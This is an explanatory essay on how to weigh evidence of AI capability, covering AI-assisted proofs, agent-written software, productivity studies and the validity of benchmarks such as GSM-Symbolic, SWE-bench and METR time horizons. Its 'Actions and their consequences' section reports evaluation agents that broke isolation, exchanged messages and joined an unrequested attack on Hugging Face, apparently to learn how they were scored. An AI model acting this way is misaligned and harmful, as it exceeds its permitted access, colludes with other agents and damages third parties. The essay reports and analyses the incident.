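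Some people accept the result and still describe the model dismissively. Cook, in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, calls Claude "an inanimate tool in the hand of a mathematician", like a piece of chalk. That comparison may settle who deserves credit, but it doesn't help a mathematician decide whether to use Claude, and nobody expects better chalk to change which conjectures are resolved. In The Indian Express' *When machines do math*, another mathematician calls the output of language models "statistically plausible, not necessarily correct", yet accepts that they have contributed to new results. The writer admits that their assumption three years earlier, that such models could only retrieve information, "has not aged well".

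The mathematician Andrew Blumberg questioned the result's worth, saying that people want to learn something from an answer and that a single counterexample is a much smaller achievement than a proof of the conjecture would have been. He may be right about its value, but the discovery of the map still disproves the claim that a word predictor could not find one.

### The unit-distance result

OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, announced in May 2026, required more trust. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. For example, the corners of a unit square have four such pairs, and four points that form two unit-sided equilateral triangles with a shared side have five. In 1946, Erdős conjectured that for any positive ε, the maximum number of such pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

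OpenAI's model constructed sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs exactly one unit apart, for some fixed δ above zero and arbitrarily large n. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) reports that the mathematician Will Sawin then gave an explicit version with Cn^1.014114 pairs, where C is a constant. Ignoring the constant, a million points would have only about 1.2 pairs per point. The result still refutes Erdős's conjecture that, for any ε above zero, the number of pairs is below n^(1+ε) for all large n, because Sawin's sets eventually exceed the limit of n^1.01 given by ε = 0.01. They remain far below the best known upper bound, which grows like n^(4/3).

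Unlike the Jacobian map, this counterexample is an infinite family, so confirming it requires checking a proof rather than evaluating a few points. According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, one person ran an internal OpenAI model and two others verified its proof. Nine outside mathematicians, including the Fields medalist Tim Gowers, then checked the argument. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon and Bloom, 2026) presents the group's shorter and somewhat more general version. OpenAI had approached these mathematicians and asked for the companion paper, but other mathematicians can check the published argument.

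Two teams have since formalized the proof in Lean. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a version with 14,831 lines and an independent one with roughly 33,000. Both versions assume two theorems from earlier literature without proving them, so the machine check depends on those theorems being correct. The team behind the shorter version compared its statements of those theorems with the original sources by hand.

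Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model behind the proof "did not invent something fundamentally new". In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman says that AI systems can pursue difficult approaches for longer than people without being overwhelmed. A system that only recombines known tools can evidently answer a question that specialists had left open for 80 years.

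### Counting the attempts

We can't infer from either disproof how often a model would succeed on other open problems. Measuring that requires choosing the problems in advance and reporting every outcome. Epoch AI, an organization that tracks progress in AI, did this with 68 of Erdős's problems and a fixed budget, and the run solved two, or about 3 per cent. That is impressive for such difficult mathematics, though the rate is poor for anyone who needs a particular problem solved.

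A mathematician who would be glad to solve any of the 68 problems still gains two results, as long as recognizing them doesn't take longer than solving the problems would have. Someone who needs one particular problem solved by a deadline gains very little.

*Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) reports a further success, this time with another company's model. Its human author told ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro that the Jacobian conjecture was false and asked whether a small counterexample to the Gaussian moments conjecture might therefore exist. The model produced one in four variables with no further human input. Claude Fable 5, shown that example, found another in three variables. Because the prompt is on record, it is clearer than in Alpöge's case what the human and the model each contributed. But mathematicians had already connected the two conjectures, and the news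 about one was a strong hint about the other. The result is therefore some evidence that models can repeat such successes within a small area of mathematics, but much weaker evidence that they can do so in mathematics generally.

Large numbers of results can give a false impression of reliability. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-generated manuscripts, and a day later it withdrew three of them. One contained a sign error, and the other two relied on a construction that the error had invalidated. The Indian Express reports that 300 (about 42 per cent) of the remaining 719 main results had formal proofs in Lean. Nobody had checked all the remaining papers to the same standard, so the three withdrawals don't show that the other 99.6 per cent are correct. The release also doesn't show how many problems the model tried and failed to solve.

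### Navier–Stokes: correctness, credit and help

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for a solution. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on September 8, 2026, presents a proof that such a breakdown can happen, along with a formalization in Lean.

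Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the Navier-Stokes problem as solved, while International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* noted that neither independent experts nor the Clay Institute had yet confirmed the proof. Two weeks later, mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the 166-page proof was technically correct, but they had learned little from it. One of them, Javier Gómez-Serrano, said it was "not written for humans".

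By mid-October, a preprint had argued that the Lean proof does not match the argument in the paper. If the Lean code proves the right theorem by a different route, the theorem is true, but no machine has checked the written argument. A formal statement that differed from the Millennium problem would be more serious, because the code might then not prove the claimed result at all. The preprint's criticism concerned the argument. On the evidence to that date, the proof is probably correct, but less certain than the Jacobian counterexample.

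A separate dispute, over credit, concerns the proof's origins. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked with Alpöge on related problems for almost a year, with extensive help from Claude and from OpenAI's programming tool Codex. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes both sides. OpenAI said it launched its effort after hearing rumors on September 1 that others had solved two Millennium problems. Buckmaster asked whether the model had trained on his and Alpöge's Codex sessions, which contained their drafts. He says OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, without answering the question about training. *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett) reports that OpenAI denied all the allegations about the proof's origins. The company acknowledged that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve a related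 problem about the forced Euler equations.

None of this affects whether the proof is correct. But if the model had learned from the drafts, the proof would be weaker evidence of what it can discover without them. Even the rumor may have helped, by suggesting that the problem was now worth attempting.

People at OpenAI also chose the problems and organized the search. Nearly 100 agents first worked on an easier problem, and then roughly 10,000 worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours. The result therefore better supports the claim that OpenAI's system can produce a proof when given a problem and an enormous amount of computing than the claim that a chatbot could do so when a user asks. OpenAI says it tried all six open Millennium problems, and on September 8 it announced a solution to one.

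The scale of the search is also relevant to Yann LeCun's doubts about long texts, in which errors can accumulate. The agents generated about 130 billion tokens on this problem. If the final paper contains 130,000 tokens, they generated about a million for each token in it, so most of their mistakes could have ended up in discarded attempts.

In July, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune that AI could not yet create a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to bridge gaps with plausible filler (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*). OpenAI published its 166-page proof seven weeks later. If the proof holds up, the limit Buzzard described soon disappeared. His reason for caution still applies to any long proof that nobody has checked.

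### Code that runs and software that people use

A program can work without being elegant or comprehensible. Nesterov observes that people treat a program as an object that runs on a computer, even when nobody can explain its method. Neural networks that beat grandmasters at chess are an example. Users can check a program by giving it inputs and comparing what it does with what they want. Tests cover only some inputs, so passing them is weaker evidence than a formal proof.

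In July 2026, Jarred Sumner reported a port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. A port moves existing software to a new language or platform. AI agents supervised by one engineer produced 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day. Nobody types or carefully reads that much code in a day, so the agents must have written most of it.

A port is an especially favorable task for agents because they can check the new program against the old one and fix any differences in behavior. Developers designing a new product have no original to compare it with. The port supports the claim that agents can rewrite a large, working program with expert supervision, but it doesn't establish a success rate for other ports. The number of lines also doesn't show how many faults remain or how much maintenance the code will need.

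Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied AI's effect on software development more widely. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding increase in downloads. If both figures applied to the same developers, each release would involve more than twice as much coding activity as before.

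This partly answers the reader of The Argument who asked where the "flood of software" was. AI increased the amount of code written far more than the amount of software that reached users. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the changes and persuade people to use the result. These steps can limit output even if agents write every line correctly, so the gap is not evidence that the code failed to work. The 30 per cent increase is also hard to reconcile with the view that these tools are useless.

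There is a similar gap in research work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering in two case studies, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the two questions ended similarly.

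Running the code confirms that an experiment produces numbers, but experts have to judge whether it was the right experiment and whether the numbers support the conclusion. These agents could therefore do an important part of the work without producing acceptable research. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed. The authors knew their own questions well enough to notice faults that a less informed reader might miss, but they may also have preferred their own approach.

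### Actions and their consequences

When an agent acts, the evidence of what it can do is a change in the world outside the conversation. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI found that its own agents had likely attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers, during an evaluation of their cybersecurity skills. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the incident. The attack took place between July 11 and 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16.

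METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated separately and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

This evidence is stronger than a company's announcement of a new ability, because the victim reported the attack before OpenAI linked it to its own agents, and OpenAI had good reason to wish the link were false. The incident shows that agents built on language models have broken into a real company's systems without anyone asking them to. It happened in a test of cyber skills with a very large number of agents, so we can't infer from it how often an ordinary programming assistant would do anything similar.

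Hugging Face's engineers had to investigate and repair their systems whether or not the agents understood what they were doing. A command has the same effect whether a person, a simple script or a language model wrote it. Computer worms, which nobody thinks understand anything, have disabled thousands of machines.

Understanding may matter for other reasons. A court might ask about it before assigning blame, and an engineer trying to predict the agents' next actions might want to know what they represented internally. But saying that the system "only predicts words" gives no reason to doubt a report of a break-in or to expect less harm next time.

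An agent can also be harmful at a success rate too low to make it useful. If it repaired software successfully in only one run out of 1,000, a customer would call it useless. But if it broke into another company at the same rate, 1,000 independent runs would have about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including at least one break-in. A single verified incident can therefore justify precautions by a security team, although it would be poor evidence that a product works.

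### From one success to an industry

The results differ in how thoroughly people have checked them, and a thorough check doesn't always support a broad claim:

| Result | Best available check | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian counterexample | Anyone can do the calculation | An expert using Claude Fable 5 disproved the conjecture once |
| Unit-distance disproof | Outside mathematicians and two Lean proofs that assume two older theorems | An OpenAI model solved a well-known open problem once |
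| Hugging Face attack | The victim's disclosure and separate reports by OpenAI and METR | Agents broke into a real company's systems once |
| Navier–Stokes proof | Expert opinion and a disputed Lean proof | Probably one success, using very large resources |
| Epoch's Erdős problems | A count of successes and failures | A rate of about 3 per cent on those problems and that budget |
| Bun port | Sumner's report and the behavior of the program | One supervised port of a large program |
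| Kirgis and colleagues | Judgment of the original authors | Agents can do the engineering for a paper that experts reject |
| Demirer and colleagues | Measurements of activity, releases and downloads | Much more coding, somewhat more software |

Only Demirer and colleagues measured anything close to a change in an industry, and the size of that change depends on whether it is measured in code, releases or downloads. A forecast based on the Bun port alone would have been far too high if it assumed that finished software grows in proportion to code.

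Vamsi Pritham Pingali, a mathematician in Bengaluru, told The Indian Express that "the journal economy will collapse" if a model as good as a Fields medalist becomes available for $100 a month. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist in Delhi, said that companies now use millions of dollars' worth of computing and energy on such proofs, and doubted that ordinary academics would have access to comparable systems.

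More proofs can also mean more work for mathematicians. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, tens of papers on the Jacobian counterexample appeared within a week, many written with the help of AI. Idrissi expects that people will have to pick out the useful results, connect them and explain them. If he is right, a model could solve far more problems while the shortage of people who can explain the solutions gets worse.

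## What test scores and test failures say about new tasks

Anyone who starts using a model because it proved a theorem or ported a program will soon give it a task nobody has tried it on. People guess how it will do from the tasks it has already attempted. Some mistakenly treat a failure on a slightly altered problem as proof that the model never had the ability, or a high test score as proof that it can do any work the test resembles.

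### The argument from altered problems

Suppose a student does well on a tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on tests from other teachers. The tutor will suspect that the student cheated or memorized the answers. Grzankowski and colleagues use this example to introduce what they call the robustness strategy. Applied to a language model, the argument is:

1. A model with a certain ability should succeed on every type of task for which that ability is enough.
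2. The model fails on a task of this type.
3. The ability is therefore no longer the best explanation of the model's successes, and we should be less confident that the model has it.

This argument only lowers our confidence. Someone who says the model never had the ability also has to rule out other causes of the failure and explain the earlier successes another way.

For *GSM-Symbolic*, a large test of this kind, researchers at Apple started from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems that need only basic arithmetic (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh et al., 2024). They turned 100 problems into templates whose names and numbers could be changed, generated 50 versions of each, and tested 25 models. They also made versions with extra clauses that lengthened the problem, or with a statement irrelevant to the answer.

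One of the problems with an irrelevant statement is about Oliver, who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. These are the percentages of correct answers for four of the models:

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant statement |
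|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

A model that had only memorized the published answers would fail once the numbers changed. GPT-4o did equally well with the new numbers, so recall of answers can't explain its score. Gemma2-9b-it, a small open model, lost about 8 points, and Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that some models had seen the original problems in training. They concede that the differences between scores on the original and new problems are not statistically significant under the assumptions of one published critique.

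Irrelevant statements lower scores much more. Showing a model eight worked versions of the same problem generally didn't help. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that current models are "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data. But GPT-4o solved 63 per cent of these problems, whose combinations of numbers it had probably never seen. That score is better evidence of an unreliable ability than of no ability. School problems rarely contain useless facts, so a model trained on them may have learned to use every number it finds.

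The result does refute some practical claims. A company that counted on 95 per cent accuracy from GPT-4o would be wrong if a fifth of its calculations came with irrelevant details, because the expected accuracy would then be 0.8 × 94.9 + 0.2 × 63.1, or about 89 per cent.

OpenAI's later model o1-preview lost about half as much accuracy as GPT-4o when problems included a useless fact. GPT-5.5 with thinking on lost no accuracy on the altered textbook problems in Ran and colleagues' study, though those problems changed a condition instead of adding a useless fact.

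### Apple's puzzles and the replies

A second Apple study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), made problems longer instead of adding distractions. It tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that could be enlarged step by step. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

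Shojaee and colleagues tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on puzzles of increasing size. They analyzed 25 attempts per model at each size and allowed Claude and DeepSeek up to 64,000 tokens. Accuracy fell to almost zero once a puzzle passed a certain size, which was around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point the models also began to write fewer reasoning tokens, although they were well below the limit. The models failed at about the same size even when the prompt contained the algorithm for solving the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had not developed problem-solving skills that generalize.

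In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiment. In another of the puzzles, River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The puzzle cannot be solved with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but Shojaee and colleagues had set such puzzles and counted the models' answers as failures.

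Lawsen also objected that long solutions do not fit within the token limit. At about 10 tokens per move, 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, so a limit of 64,000 rules out a full answer for 13 or more disks. But eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen accepted that the collapse came well before the limit. Lawsen suggested that the models cut their answers short, as one did when it wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

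In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible River Crossing puzzles and the towers of more than 12 disks. They also reported that with eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40. A model that stops early may only be saving space, but an illegal move is a mistake, so this is good evidence against Lawsen's explanation for the smaller towers.

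*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested both objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten attempts at each puzzle. The model had to give only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, so no answer had to be long, but it still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, with trouble starting at four disks. They often moved disks back and forth, making legal moves but getting no closer to the goal.

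When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested River Crossing with only solvable puzzles, Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across with a four-person boat. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where few sequences of crossings work. Apple's Tower of Hanoi result held up in a fairer test, but its River Crossing scores for six or more pairs were worthless as evidence about the models.

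Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks. They almost always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. The program is a standard textbook exercise, so the models may have recalled it. Shojaee and colleagues compare this to a student using software in an exam on integration by hand. That is a good reason to forbid programs when testing whether a model can carry out a long procedure by itself, but someone who just needs the solution would let the model write the program.

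### Competence and performance

A model may be competent at something and still fail a task that also demands something else. The usual example is miscounting the letters in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues compare that mistake to a problem with eyesight, because the model receives tokens instead of letters. The comparison is imperfect, because GPT-4 spelled almost every word correctly in McCoy and colleagues' test, so it had information about the letters. Either way, the mistake is poor evidence about whether a model can count the invoices in a folder.

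People make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion and don't conclude from it that these people can't read. Some language models make this kind of mistake with an old riddle in which a boy's father dies in a crash and the surgeon says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models have given this answer even when told that the mother had died or that the surgeon was a man.

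Grzankowski and colleagues think that in both cases a familiar question triggers a learned answer too quickly. If so, the riddle shows that a model sometimes answers without checking the details, but not whether it could check them. But similar mistakes can have different causes. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, trace biases in models to human errors in the training text, to the architecture and to the preferences of the people who rate responses. They also report that older information in a prompt interferes with recall of newer updates much more in models than in humans. A model can therefore make a humanlike mistake without having the underlying competence that a human has.

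Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much a failure counts as evidence that a model lacks an ability. Suppose a model with the ability would fail an altered problem 10 per cent of the time, and a model without it 90 per cent of the time. One failure divides the odds that the model has the ability by nine. But if the problem also requires a confusing answer format, so that even a capable model fails 80 per cent of the time, and the failure rate for a model without the ability is still 90 per cent, the same failure divides the odds by only 1.1.

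A failure is therefore strong evidence when researchers have shown that the model can handle everything else in the task, and when it keeps failing in other formats, with more time and with hints. The Tower of Hanoi results come fairly close to meeting this standard for the models of 2025, because neither shorter answers nor a written algorithm helped. BERT's fall to chance on the altered arguments is even stronger evidence, because it had succeeded only while the cue was there.

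Failures still matter in practice. A model that miscounts letters is no use to a publisher who needs them counted, even if its internal procedures would let it count correctly in better conditions.

### What a high score is evidence of

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Its construct validity is how well its scores support claims about the ability it is supposed to measure. GSM8K, for example, is supposed to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, but it consists of school word problems and gives credit only for the exact answer. Someone who infers from a high score that a model can reason about mathematics is assuming that success on those problems reflects that ability.

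*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well benchmark designers justify that link. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested or vague. Only 53 per cent offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, and fewer than one in ten used complete tasks from real work.

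The choice of questions can also bias a score. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A good score on it doesn't predict how a model will do with numbers that are harder to work with.

Only 16 per cent of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true rate on such questions is about 72 to 88 per cent, so another model that gets 84 right may be no better.

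The review covers papers published up to 2024, and two reviewers judging the same paper agreed only moderately. It counts good and bad practices but doesn't measure how misleading each benchmark is. A benchmark with a vague definition can still predict performance on real work well, though its users have less reason to expect that.

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of what makes a test valid. On the causal account, the ability must exist inside the system and produce the scores. This requirement resembles Bender's demand for a theory of the mechanism. On the inferential account, there must be enough evidence for the way people interpret and use the scores. Freiesleben prefers a third account, proposed by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl in 1955, which defines an ability by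 its network of relations to other abilities and tasks.

Human scores on different reasoning tests tend to rise and fall together, and they are also related to working memory. If models' scores on a new "reasoning" benchmark followed their vocabulary scores much more closely than their scores on other reasoning tests, that would be a reason to doubt that the benchmark measures reasoning. Researchers can check this without first working out what happens inside the model. But these relations were found in humans, and Freiesleben acknowledges that models' abilities may be related in other ways. A company that wants a model for one job can avoid this problem by testing the model on a sample of that job.

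### When the answer key is wrong

Even a well-designed benchmark can contain mistakes. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real faults in open-source software. A model has to repair each one, and a set of tests checks the repair. AI companies long used the benchmark to compare their models' programming skills, but in February 2026 OpenAI published an audit concluding that it no longer measured those skills well.

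The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that OpenAI examined 138 of the benchmark's problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them had tests that rejected correct repairs. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. In the same year, it audited a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and found faulty tasks there too.

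One of the two faults lowers the score and the other raises it. Tests that accept only a particular version of a repair can reject a good one, while a model that has seen the published repair can reproduce the accepted version. Above roughly 84 per cent, a model can gain points only on problems with faulty tests, where having seen the published repair is especially useful. So a rise from 85 to 90 per cent could reflect better programming or better recall, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

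The audit does not support the claim that these models can't program. It shows that the models did better on some of the problems than their scores suggested. OpenAI sells such models and might benefit from that conclusion, but other programmers can run a disputed repair and see whether it works.

### Half the time, or four times in five

METR reports scores in a form closer to practical work. It measures how long each task takes skilled people, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50 per cent. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes.

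Both figures describe one model on one set of tasks. Saying that Opus 4.5 "can do five-hour tasks" means that it would complete about half of them and fail the rest. If a manager can accept at most one failure in five, the relevant figure is less than half an hour. The horizon also depends on which tasks METR includes. On the revised set in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the 50 per cent figure for Opus 4.5 was 5 hours 20 minutes. In May 2026, METR warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which the newest models had begun to reach.

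The horizon shrinks quickly as the required reliability rises. If METR's curve kept its shape, the two published figures for the original tasks would imply a 90 per cent horizon of about 7 minutes and a 99 per cent horizon of about 7 seconds. The last figure is absurd as a description of the model, which can do many longer tasks almost without fail. A curve fitted around the middle of the range is a poor guide to very high reliability.

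Small risks of error can add up over a long task, as in LeCun's argument about long texts. If a job has 100 steps and the model gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it completes the job about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9 per cent per step, it succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. An agent that gets 1 per cent of steps wrong but notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes also succeeds about 90 per cent of the time.

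The measured results don't fit a constant risk per step very well. METR measured a 50 per cent horizon of 289 minutes for Opus 4.5. If every minute of human work carried the same risk of failure, the 80 per cent horizon would be 93 minutes, but METR found 27 minutes. Opus 4.5 must therefore have failed some tasks that people finish quickly and completed others that take people many hours.

The Tower of Hanoi shows a similar mismatch. A first mistake around move 40 suggests an error rate of about 2.5 per cent per move. At that rate, a model would solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, slightly less than half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. Random sampling alone doesn't explain the mistakes either. When Shojaee and colleagues set DeepSeek-R1's temperature to zero, it still failed with eight disks, whereas it solved 18 per cent of those puzzles with ordinary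 sampling.

### Forecasting from behavior alone

A user who can't inspect a model's training or activations can still look for patterns in its past results to predict how it will do on a new task. The simplest prediction uses the average score, but the average doesn't account for the skills each task requires. Suppose a model is strong in mathematics and weak in law, and gets 70 per cent on a mixed test. It probably has a much better than 70 per cent chance of calculating a mortgage payment correctly, and a lower than 70 per cent chance of correctly interpreting an unusual clause in the mortgage contract.

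In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) built a forecasting method on this idea. They rated questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, including the knowledge and kinds of reasoning each question demands. They compared these ratings with a model's successes to estimate how it copes with rising demands on each scale, then used the estimates to predict its results on questions it had not answered. About 88 per cent of the predictions for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B were correct.

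How impressive the forecast's accuracy is depends on how often the models succeed. If a model answers 80 per cent of questions correctly, someone who always predicts success will be right 80 per cent of the time. Making the forecast also requires past results from the same model, so the ratings alone aren't enough to forecast how a newly released model will do.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) addresses the related problem of predicting a model's score on a whole benchmark from its scores on others. Larger models tend to do better on everything, so a statistical method for finding a common ability behind the scores may just measure the models' size. Methods based on size, however, treat every score as exact, so they fit the errors in the benchmarks along with the abilities.

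Kearns combined the two approaches. In his model, size influences several abilities, and those abilities influence the scores, with some allowance for error. Using results from a public leaderboard of open models, he found that his model predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than the method based on size. The model predicts an average over many questions, so it can help someone choose between AI models but not decide whether to trust a particular answer.

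All these methods assume that tasks that look similar to the forecaster are similar for the model. The shift ciphers are a counterexample. GPT-4 usually decoded a shift of 3 but almost never a shift of 2, probably because a shift of 2 is rarer in training text. Shojaee and colleagues similarly suspect that the models they tested did badly on short River Crossing puzzles because the web contains few examples of them. Where a company provides access, detectors that read a model's activations can also warn about individual answers.
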